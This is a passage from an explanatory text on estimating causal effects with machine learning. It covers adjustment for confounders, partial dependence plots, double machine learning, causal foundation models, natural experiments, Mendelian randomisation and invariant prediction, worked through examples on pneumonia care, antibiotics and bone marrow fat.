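*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) lists two standard assumptions to check at this step. First, the treatment must not have hidden versions with different effects. This would be a problem if "intensive care" meant a ventilator at one hospital and closer observation at another. Second, one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome. This assumption fails in a full hospital, where giving a bed to one patient may deny it to the next.

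The next step is to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph for the example has three arrows: asthma → intensive care, asthma → death, and intensive care → death. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than including it, because a missing arrow means there is no direct effect, while an included one allows an effect of any size.

Different graphs can imply the same correlations, so the researcher has to draw the arrows partly from knowledge of how the hospital works. Someone who knew the admission policy, for example, would draw an arrow from asthma to intensive care. A variable's role in the graph also depends on which effect the researcher is studying. Asthma is a confounder for the effect of intensive care, while intensive care is a mediator for the effect of asthma.

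### Choose what to adjust for

Confounding arises through **back-door paths**, which are paths in the graph from the treatment to the outcome that begin with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The other arrows can point in either direction. The example has one back-door path, intensive care ← asthma → death.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out the back-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993. A set of variables Z is suitable for adjustment if

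- the treatment affects none of them, and
- together they block every back-door path.

Adjusting for a common cause, or for the middle variable of a chain, blocks a path. A collider blocks a path without any adjustment, and adjusting for it, or for one of its consequences, opens the path. If Z meets both conditions, the **back-door adjustment** formula gives the effect of the treatment:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

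where the sum runs over all values of Z. The formula weights each group by its share of all patients, not by its share of those who received the treatment. In the example, Z is asthma, so

risk with intensive care: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.2%

risk without it: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 12% = 12.8%

Treating everyone instead of no one would therefore prevent 8.6 deaths per 100 patients. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients gives 12.1% − 4.7% = 7.4 percentage points. This underestimates the benefit, because a third of the patients in intensive care have asthma, compared with about 1% of the rest.

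**Identification** means showing that a formula like this recovers the effect from the available data under stated assumptions. It concerns what we could learn from the data if we had unlimited cases, so a larger sample cannot make up for a failure of identification.

Adjusting for every variable in the records can introduce errors. Suppose the records include each patient's blood oxygen after a day of treatment. If intensive care saves lives partly by raising blood oxygen, comparing patients with the same oxygen level hides that part of the benefit. Leaving such a variable out does not always solve the problem. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines studies that compare changes over time, where a variable may be affected by the treatment and also influence how the outcome would have developed without it. In that case, the estimate can be biased whether or not the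 variable is included.

A less obvious problem is that adjusting for a confounder can introduce a new bias, as in one of the graphs that Zhao and Hastie draw. As a medical example, suppose that taking antibiotics before arrival influences both admission to intensive care and survival. The patient's town influences antibiotic use and the number of intensive care beds, and the patient's income influences antibiotic use and survival. Antibiotic use is a confounder, so researchers have to adjust for it. But it is also a collider between town and income. Among patients who took antibiotics, town and income become correlated, which creates a non-causal correlation between intensive care and survival. Adjusting for town or income as well removes this bias.

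Even with the right variables, estimating a causal effect requires that every kind of patient have some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called positivity or overlap. In the example, only 1% of patients have asthma and did not receive intensive care. In a data set of 14,199 patients, that would be about 142 people, and the 20% risk would be based only on them. If hospitals sent every asthma patient to intensive care, a network would still output a risk for asthma patients without it, but no data would support that number. In the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) notes that collecting the right data for asthma would be unethical, since it would mean withholding treatment from people at high risk.

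### Partial dependence plots

With many variables, a researcher can't fill in a table by hand, but a trained network g can supply the estimate of E[Y | x, z] that the formula needs. The researcher sets the treatment to a value x for every case in the data, leaves the other inputs as they are, runs the network on all n cases and averages the outputs:

PD(x) = (1/n) · Σ g(x, zi)

Repeating this for different values of x and drawing the results as a curve gives a **partial dependence plot**. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed it in 2001 to display complicated models.

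Zhao and Hastie point out that this formula is identical to back-door adjustment, with all the other inputs as Z. The plot therefore estimates the causal effect of a feature if the network's output is close to the true E[Y | x, z], the other inputs block every back-door path, and the feature affects none of them. We can check only the first condition with held-out data, because the other two are about the causal graph.

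In the pneumonia example, suppose a network has learned the four risks in the first table exactly. Its partial dependence on intensive care falls from 12.8% without it to 4.2% with it, which is the correct effect. Its partial dependence on asthma rises from 9.8% without asthma to 16.2% with it, an increase of 6.4 points, whereas the total effect of asthma under current practice is a decrease of 3.0 points. The plot for asthma holds intensive care fixed even though asthma affects it, so it leaves out the reduction in risk that comes from patients with asthma getting better treatment.

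Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that partial dependence plots show direct effects in this sense. In one of their simulations, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' salaries S. Leaving out the random noise,

F = 2P³

S = F − P²

If income (P) rises from 0 to 1, funding (F) rises from 0 to 2 and salaries rise by 2 − 1 = 1. With funding held fixed, the same rise in income lowers salaries by 1, so the direct effect is negative although the total effect is positive. Loftus and colleagues propose giving the plotting method a causal graph of the inputs, so that funding changes along with income. Their method still describes the model, whose predictions may not match the world. When they trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the simulated data, its predictions rose with income at fixed funding,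 although true salaries fell. Income almost determines funding in these data, so the forest probably had too few cases to separate their effects.

Zhao and Hastie also applied the plots to real data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw data, prices tend to be higher further from the city's employment centres. With the other attributes held fixed, a random forest's predictions fell with distance, which makes more sense if people pay to live near work. For air pollution, the plots were nearly flat until nitrogen oxides reached a fairly high level, where predicted prices dropped. Interpreting this drop as an effect of pollution requires assuming that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that no confounder is missing. Zhao and Hastie consider the first assumption reasonable, but leave open whether confounding explains the drop. They recommend using such plots to suggest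 causal hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with a carefully designed study or an experiment.

### Why one model's scores are not all effects

Researchers often train one network on every available feature, rank the features by importance and discuss each as a possible cause. Even if the ranking describes the network faithfully, it isn't a reliable guide to causes, because estimating the effects of different features usually requires adjusting for different variables. In the pneumonia network, the score for intensive care corresponds to a total effect, while the score for asthma corresponds to a direct effect. Adding blood oxygen after a day of treatment would probably improve the predictions, but the score for intensive care would then correspond to only a partial effect too.

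SHAP values have the same problem because they also depend on which other inputs the network has. Caruana and colleagues warn that even the curves in their readable model would change if they added or removed features and retrained it. To answer a causal question, the researcher should choose one treatment, select the adjustment variables for it and train a model for that purpose. The contributions of the adjustment variables then don't need a causal interpretation.

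Even when the adjustment is right, methods that predict well often distort estimates of individual effects by design. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which ordinary regression estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. For prediction, it can be better to shrink the uncertain 4 towards zero, because using it would add more noise than information. If that coefficient belongs to the treatment, the model will predict better but underestimate the treatment's effect.

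*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bias in simulations based on real patient records. The true effect of a surgical procedure was to lower the risk of inflammation of the pancreas by 6.2 percentage points. With samples of 200 patients, back-door adjustment using TabPFN, a network that often predicts very well on tables of data, gave estimates that were off by 4.3 points on average. Using separate models for treated and untreated patients, so that no model could underweight the treatment, reduced this error to 3.2 points. Logistic regression was off by 0.5 points.

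### Double machine learning

Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, lets flexible models handle the confounders while limiting the damage from their errors. Suppose a confounder X influences a treatment D and an outcome Y:

D = 0.8·X + v

Y = D + 2·X + e

where X, v and e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true effect of D on Y is 1. Regressing Y on D alone gives

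cov(D, Y) / var(D) = (1.64 + 2 × 0.8) / 1.64 = 1.98

which is nearly twice the true effect, because high values of D tend to occur with high values of X. Double machine learning removes the influence of X from both variables:

1. Divide the cases into two halves. On one half, train one model to predict D from X and another to predict Y from X.
2. On the other half, subtract the predictions from the actual values. What remains of each variable is its residual.
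3. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every case has residuals from models that did not see it in training.
4. Regress the residuals of Y on the residuals of D.

The ideal prediction of D from X is 0.8·X, which leaves a residual of v. The ideal prediction of Y from X is 0.8·X + 2·X = 2.8·X, which leaves v + e. Regressing v + e on v gives 1, the true effect. The remaining variation in D is unrelated to X, so X can't explain why Y varies with it.

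A network will not find 0.8 and 2.8 exactly. Say it predicts D as 0.7·X and Y as 2.5·X. The residuals are then v + 0.1·X and v + e + 0.3·X, and the estimate is

(1 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.1²) = 1.02

For comparison, suppose a researcher corrected only the outcome, subtracting 1.7·X from Y instead of the correct 2·X, also an error of 0.3. Regressing the result on D would give 1 + 0.3 × 0.8/1.64 = 1.15. Correcting both Y and D multiplies the two models' errors together, so two small errors produce a much smaller one. Dividing the data matters because a flexible model can partly memorise its training cases, which would make their residuals misleading.

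The plain version of the method assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If the effect varies, the estimate is an average that gives more weight to the kinds of people whose treatment varied most. In the pneumonia example, the estimate would be 8.4 deaths prevented per 100 patients instead of 8.6, because nearly all asthma patients received the same treatment. Other versions estimate the ordinary average.

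Double machine learning still requires the researcher to choose X correctly. If nobody recorded X, the answer remains 1.98, however good the models are.

### Hidden confounders and sensitivity analysis

The assumption that there are no hidden confounders, which statisticians call **ignorability**, fails most often. Stith and colleagues note that it is also untestable in practice. Testing it would require knowing how treated patients would have done without treatment, and nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. For the same reason, we can check a network's predictions against held-out data, but not its estimate of an effect.

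Without this assumption, the data can only narrow the effect to a range. In the pneumonia example, 27% of all patients received intensive care, and 1.3% of all patients received it and died. The other 73% might all have survived with intensive care, or all have died, so the risk if everyone received it lies between 1.3% and 74.3%. By the same reasoning, the risk if nobody received it lies between 8.8% and 35.8%. Intensive care could therefore prevent up to 34.6 deaths per 100 patients or cause up to 65.4. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide, so it always includes zero.

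**Sensitivity analysis** looks for a middle ground by calculating how the estimate would change with hidden confounders of different strengths. Suppose doctors tend not to send very frail patients to intensive care, and the records don't include frailty. Frail patients die more often anyway, so intensive care would look more effective than it is. Let γ be the number of percentage points by which frailty raises the risk of death, and let δ be how much more common frailty is among untreated patients than among treated patients with the same asthma status. If γ and δ are the same for all patients, then

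estimated benefit = true benefit + γ · δ

| Extra risk from frailty (γ) | Difference in how common it is (δ) | True benefit if the estimate is 8.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | 8.6 − 2.0 = 6.6 |
| 20 points | 20 points | 8.6 − 4.0 = 4.6 |
| 20 points | 43 points | 8.6 − 8.6 = 0 |

The researcher then has to judge whether the last row is plausible. Leaving out asthma, a confounder that is in the data, changed the estimate by only 1.2 points, so frailty would have to distort it about seven times as much to account for the whole benefit. The estimate is more credible if doctors say that they rarely consider frailty, but it is weak evidence if they say that frailty is the main thing they consider.

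Hidden confounding can also make an estimated benefit too small, as when doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care and the records don't show how sick they were. Separately, Caruana's slides mention that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, their higher risk compared with other patients given the same level of hospital treatment would still understate how dangerous pneumonia is for someone with asthma who arrives late.

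### Networks trained to estimate effects

Since 2025, researchers have trained networks that take a whole data set as input and output an estimated causal effect. Stith and colleagues call them causal foundation models. Real data don't include the true effects that such a network needs for training, so the developers generate artificial worlds, in four steps:

1. Draw a random causal graph, with random equations linking the variables.
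2. Generate a table of observations from it.
3. Replace the equation for the treatment with a fixed value, and calculate what happens to the outcome.
4. Train the network to predict the result of step 3 from the table in step 2.

After millions of such exercises, a user can enter a new table and get an estimate without further training.

These networks still rely on assumptions, which are now built into the choice of artificial worlds used for training. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) identifies this choice as the main difference between the existing networks. CausalPFN, for example, learned only from worlds without hidden confounders. Its developers proved that its estimate approaches the true value as the data grow only if the effect is identifiable in the kinds of worlds it was trained on. The network in *Do-PFN* (2025)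 trained on worlds with and without hidden confounders, which was meant to make it report more uncertainty when several explanations fit the data. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduces CausalFM, which has separate models for different sets of assumptions, so the user has to know which set applies.

Stith and colleagues compared all three with older methods on two job-training data sets with simulated outcomes. The T-learner trains separate models for treated and untreated people. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them, which makes the two groups comparable. The table shows each method's error in estimating the average effect, as a percentage of the true effect.

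| Method | Error, 16,177 people | Error, 2,675 people | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | 34% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% | not reported |

CausalPFN was competitive and about a hundred times faster than the T-learner, whose running time was mostly tuning. Do-PFN and CausalFM estimated almost no effect in either data set, which Stith and colleagues attribute to a systematic shrinkage towards zero. The simulated outcomes depended only on recorded variables, so the comparison tests how well each method estimates an effect only when the main assumption, that there are no hidden confounders, holds.

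CausalPFN did worse in the simulations by Mourao and colleagues, although the assumptions held there too. With 200 patients, its estimates differed from the true effect of 6.2 by an average of 3.0 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect 76% of the time, compared with 94.5% for logistic regression with back-door adjustment. Stith and colleagues say it is unclear whether Mourao and colleagues calibrated the network first. Calibration could have improved the intervals, but a lack of it would not by itself explain the error in the estimates.

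When the assumption fails, knowledge of the causal graph can help. *Use What You Know* (2026) presents a network that accepts partial information about which variables cause which. On 30,000 artificial data sets, it was only slightly better than CausalPFN when the back-door criterion held, but much better when the criterion failed. Those data sets came from the same source as the new network's training data, which probably gave it an advantage. Other networks report a range where a single number isn't justified. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) deals with effects that the data can only bound, and *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a network to perform the sensitivity analysis.

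Networks trained only to forecast estimate causal effects poorly, even when given the right confounder. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested whether several of them could predict the effect of changing one input in artificial time series. Ordinary least-squares regression removed all of the error due to confounding when given the confounder. With the same information, 89% of that error remained for a version of TabPFN built for time series, and 88% for Google's TimesFM-2.5. A third network, TiRex-2, relied so heavily on the confounder that it underestimated the input's effect even in data where the input had been randomised.

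## Confirming a cause by experiment or natural variation

Adjustment fails when nobody recorded the confounder, and improving the network cannot fix this. A randomised experiment avoids the problem because chance determines who receives the treatment.

The pneumonia patients' records don't include frailty. If frailty adds 20 percentage points to the risk of death, and doctors' choices make it 20 points more common among the untreated, the estimated benefit of treatment is 4 points too high. If a coin flip instead determined who was treated, with 1,000 patients in each group and 30% of all patients frail, the share of frail patients would typically differ between the groups by about 2 points, which would distort the estimate by only 0.4 points. Four times as many patients would halve that error. Random assignment limits every other unrecorded difference between patients in the same way, and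 an ordinary confidence interval already allows for the error that remains.

Inspecting a network can identify a feature worth testing, but it can't confirm that the feature is a cause. The network that best fits a set of records is the same whether the barometer needle follows the weather or controls it.

### Turning a pattern into an experiment

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks in the data that HypotheSAEs analysed, but they usually differed from the alternatives in other ways. A new experiment could separate the effect of mentioning surprise from the effects of those other differences.

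An editor would write two versions of each headline, one with an expression of surprise and one without, and keep the facts, length and style the same. People who don't know the purpose of the study should then compare the versions and report any other difference they notice. If they find the versions that express surprise vaguer, for example, vagueness could explain the extra clicks.

A third version would change a control feature that the network ignores, such as the order of two names. Any rewriting might affect clicks by making a headline less natural, and the control measures that effect. The control should also be a feature that specialists don't expect to matter, because a network can ignore a real cause when another feature carries the same information. For example, a network that predicts who plays basketball might ignore nutrition if height is also an input.

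The researcher should choose the outcome and the sample size before seeing any results. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Stopping as soon as the result looks significant causes the same kind of error. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common rule for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p · (1 − p) / d²

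where p is the average frequency of the outcome and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a rise in clicks from 2.0% to 2.2%, each version needs about 16 × 0.021 × 0.979 / 0.002² = 82,000 readers. They should be spread over many articles, since 82,000 readers of one headline would reveal only how surprise affects that headline.

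Some features cannot be tested with such an experiment. Researchers cannot set a patient's age, but they could change something that comes with age, such as loss of muscle. Retouching a scan changes only the picture, not the patient's disease, so they would instead have to change the condition that produces the sign on the scan. Altering appearance can be the right choice when the outcome is somebody's reaction to it, as in the experiment with morphed faces.

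### Chemical substructures and new antibiotics

Chemistry suits this approach well because a chemist can buy or make a molecule with the feature in question and add it to a dish of bacteria. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes an early success by Stokes and colleagues, who trained a network on how well 2,335 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. The network led them to halicin, an antibiotic that works in a new way.

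In a paper that *Nature* published online in December 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues wanted to find out which part of a molecule their neural networks' predictions depended on. They first tested 39,312 compounds for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They trained the networks on these results, then used them to score 12,076,365 other compounds.

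For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the team searched for a rationale, a small connected part of the molecule that would get a high activity score by itself. This tests whether the part is sufficient for a high score, so the score might not fall if the part were removed. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible new class of antibiotic.

The team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against *S. aureus* were concentrated in the classes identified from the rationales. One class was effective against two kinds of bacteria that resist common antibiotics, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the bacteria did not readily develop resistance to it. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or the thigh, treatment reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

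These results are strong evidence about the compounds' effects, since the researchers decided which bacteria and which mice received them. The evidence about the substructures is less direct, because molecules that share a rationale often resemble each other in other ways that could explain a high success rate in their class. The cleanest test, as with headlines, is to make pairs of molecules that differ only in the substructure and see whether removing it eliminates the activity.

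The networks also could not show how the compounds kill bacteria. Wong told MIT News that there was "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across a bacterium's membrane that helps to power the cell. A chemist can use the substructure to guide a search, but evidence of how the compounds work has to come from experiments on bacteria.

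In 2023 the non-profit Phare Bio planned to analyse the compounds further, while Collins's laboratory worked on designing new ones. In 2025, Krishnan, Collins and colleagues reported in *Cell* that they had used generative networks to design antibiotics from scratch. Of the 24 designs they synthesised, seven were selectively active against bacteria, and two of these reduced infections in mice. Success in mice is still an early stage, and Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) write in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that around 90% of traditional drug candidates fail before or during the first phase of human trials, because of toxicity or lack of efficacy.

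### Natural experiments with doctors and judges

When an experiment would be unethical or impractical, chance may already have done part of the work. Suppose patients with pneumonia see whichever doctor is on duty, and one doctor uses intensive care more readily than the other:

| Doctor | Patients sent to intensive care | Patients who die |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 9.0% |
| B | 20% | 10.6% |

Both doctors see the same mix of patients, including the same share of frail ones. The difference in deaths therefore comes from the doctors, and if intensive care is all that separates them, its effect is

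(9.0 − 10.6) / (0.40 − 0.20) = −8

or 8 deaths prevented for every 100 additional patients in intensive care. The choice of doctor is an **instrument**, something that changes the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The calculation needs no record of frailty, but it makes four assumptions:

- The doctors really do differ in how often they use intensive care.
- Chance decides which doctor a patient sees.
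- The doctor affects survival only through intensive care. This fails if doctor A also gives antibiotics sooner.
- Doctor A would admit every patient whom doctor B would admit.

The data can confirm only the first. The result applies only to patients whom the two doctors would treat differently, so it provides little evidence about those so ill that both would admit them. The estimate is also imprecise, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies the random error in the death rates by five.

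Courts that assign cases almost at random also create natural experiments. In a 2018 paper, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang compared defendants assigned to strict and lenient bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. They found that jail before trial made defendants more likely to plead guilty and less likely to hold a formal job later. In a study like this, a researcher can repeat the comparison separately for people with high and low scores from a neural network, to test whether the treatment helps those with high scores most.

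### Gene variants as instruments for traits in scans

Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random. Mendelian randomisation uses this variation as an instrument for traits that researchers can't assign. According to a review of research using *UK Biobank*, a large British health database, the method's main advantage is that a person's genes are fixed at conception, so diet or illness in later life can't confound them. Such studies have supported a protective effect of a Mediterranean diet against dementia, but not a causal link between sleep and Alzheimer's disease.

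Neural networks can measure a trait in tens of thousands of scans, enough to find gene variants related to it. Xu, Mesa-Eguiagaray and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical implications of bone marrow adiposity identified by phenome-wide association*, studied the fat inside bones. Their networks located four sites on MRI scans from UK Biobank, so the team could calculate the share of fat in the marrow at each. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this share predicted 47 diseases first diagnosed at least six months after the scan. The table gives the odds ratios for two of them, per standard deviation of marrow fat.

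| Site | People | Osteoporosis | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the thigh bone | 45,288 | 1.52 | not significant |
| Whole hip | 45,187 | 1.69 | 0.81 |
| Shaft of the thigh bone | 44,099 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Spine | 48,427 | 1.41 | 1.39 |

Higher marrow fat was associated with more osteoporosis (fragile bones) at every site. It was also associated with more diabetes at the spine, but with less at two other sites. Neither pattern establishes a cause. Osteoporosis can develop for years before it is diagnosed, so a six-month gap does not rule out that the disease came first.

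The team therefore turned to gene variants associated with marrow fat. People whose variants predisposed them to more marrow fat had more osteoporosis and more fractures. The team also applied Mendelian randomisation to osteoporosis, fractures and type 2 diabetes, and the results suggested that marrow fat in the hip and in the shaft of the thigh bone contributes to osteoporosis.

The basic calculation is the same as for the doctors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a variant raises marrow fat by 0.10 standard deviations and the log-odds of osteoporosis by 0.03. The estimated effect of one standard deviation of fat is then 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, an odds ratio of 1.35. The three main assumptions look like this for marrow fat:

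*The variants affect the trait.* Researchers usually require a very small p-value for the association between each variant and the trait. *Mendelian Randomization and Double Machine Learning Modeling Reveal Brain Imaging‐Derived Phenotypes*, which tested 1,366 measurements from brain scans against 18 autoimmune and inflammatory diseases, used a threshold of 0.00000005.

*Nothing influences both the variants and the disease.* Ancestry can influence both, because some variants are more common in some populations, which may also differ in diet or medical care. Xu and colleagues analysed only people of white ancestry, which reduces the problem but leaves open whether the results apply to anyone else.

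*The variants affect the disease only through the trait.* This is the most doubtful assumption here. A variant that also acts by another route has **pleiotropy**. For example, marrow fat cells and bone-building cells develop from the same stem cells. A variant that makes more stem cells become fat cells would leave fewer to build bone, so it could cause osteoporosis even if the fat were harmless.

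If π is a variant's effect on the trait and α its effect on the disease by other routes, then

estimated effect = true effect + α / π

If 0.02 of the 0.03 above comes through another route, the true effect is only 0.1, an odds ratio of 1.11. A weak instrument makes the error much larger. If π were 0.02, with α and the true effect unchanged, the estimate would be 1.1, an odds ratio of 3.0. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* lists the same two limits, instrument strength and pleiotropy, for studies of heart scans.

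Researchers can reduce the problem by dropping variants linked to known confounders, as the study of brain scans did, or by checking whether different variants give similar estimates. Xu and colleagues included MR-HORSE, a method that allows for some pleiotropy. *Leveraging multimodal neuroimaging and GWAS for identifying modality-level causal pathways* tests one type of brain scan at a time while accounting for effects that the other types pick up. But if most variants for marrow fat act through the shared stem cells, they could give similar estimates that are all misleading.

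The evidence is therefore stronger than the odds ratios in the table, but weaker than a trial. A trial would also show what happens if a drug lowers marrow fat at age 65, which is more useful to a doctor than the effect of gene variants that change it slightly over a whole lifetime.

### Relationships that stay the same when conditions change

Data from several places or periods with different conditions can also provide evidence of a cause, even if nobody knows exactly what changed. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) starts from the idea that if a model uses all the direct causes of an outcome, their relationship to the outcome stays the same when something changes the causes or any other variable except the outcome. If the model leaves out a direct cause or replaces it with a more distant one, the relationship may change.

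Suppose exposure to dust (X) damages the lungs (Y), and the damage affects a breathing test (Z):

Y = X + e

Z = Y + u

All variables have mean 0, and e has variance 1. At the first hospital, X and u also have variance 1. At the second, exposure varies more (variance 3) and the test is less precise (u has variance 4). The table gives the best formula for predicting lung damage at each hospital, with its average squared error in brackets.

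| Features used | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (2.0) | 0 (4.0) |
| X | X (1.0) | X (1.0) |
| Z | 0.67·Z (0.67) | 0.50·Z (2.0) |
| X and Z | 0.5·X + 0.5·Z (0.5) | 0.8·X + 0.2·Z (0.8) |

Only the model based on the cause, X, has both the same formula and the same error at the two hospitals. To check this, we fit the model again at the second hospital and compare the formula and error, whereas external validation measures how well a finished model predicts there.

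Peters and colleagues test every possible set of features in this way and keep those whose relationship with the outcome doesn't change detectably. They report only the features that appear in every remaining set, which makes the method cautious. With data from a single hospital, there is no change to detect, so even the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. The same would happen if only the breathing test differed between the hospitals, because lung damage would then have the same distribution at both. More varied conditions allow the method to identify more causes.

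The guarantee against false causes requires that nothing changes the outcome except through the variables in the model. Dust exposure would fail the test if the second hospital's patients also smoked more and nobody recorded it. Peters and colleagues mainly consider cases without hidden confounders. The number of sets to search also grows quickly, with 20 features forming more than a million. The search needs variables that are meaningful individually, so it isn't suited to raw pixels.

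#### Whether causal features predict better elsewhere

If causal relationships are stable, a model that uses only causes might work better in new places. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, income, voting and deaths in hospital. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to choose a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a larger set of features that plausibly do. They trained models on one population and tested them on another, such as people in a different region or with a different type of insurance.

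Models with all the features were at least as accurate as the others in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the original and new populations. Their accuracy usually fell no more than the others' in the new population, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less than that of the models limited to clear causes. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better. In the five tasks with features that the outcome affects, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes, adding these features to the causes improved accuracy in the new population.

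The sets of clear causes were often very small, such as 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital. In 7 tasks, models limited to these causes often did little more than predict the more common answer. But models that used the larger sets of plausible causes did not outperform models that used all the features either.

The lung example shows why this is compatible with the theory. Take the first hospital's formula with both features, 0.5·X + 0.5·Z, and use it without changes elsewhere. Its error is

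0.25 + 0.25 × (variance of u)

while the formula based on X alone always has an error of 1. At the first hospital, the model with both features has half the error of the causal one. If the variance of u doubles, it is still ahead, with an error of 0.75. Only when the variance exceeds 3 does the causal model win. The theory promises that a causal model has the smallest worst-case error when changes to the features can be arbitrarily large. It doesn't promise the smallest error after a moderate change, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations also needed a strong shift before causal features came out ahead.

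The theory also assumes that the model includes every direct cause, which is rarely possible with real data. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the data sets and found that many of the features labelled causal were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most. For income, these included place of birth and race. Many of the other features had stable relationships with the outcome. They conclude that some labels were wrong or hidden confounders were present, so the tests did not meet the theory's conditions. That is a fair defence of the theory, but anyone choosing features for a real hospital also has incomplete records and uncertain labels.

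A causal effect can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. A model's accuracy in a new population is therefore not evidence of whether it relies on causes.

Causal knowledge should matter more when a decision changes the relationship that the network learned. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the non-causal features reversed their relationship with the outcome, and the causal model predicted better. Nastl and Hardt suggest the pneumonia patients as a real case worth testing, because sending those with asthma home would remove the intensive care that had kept their risk low.
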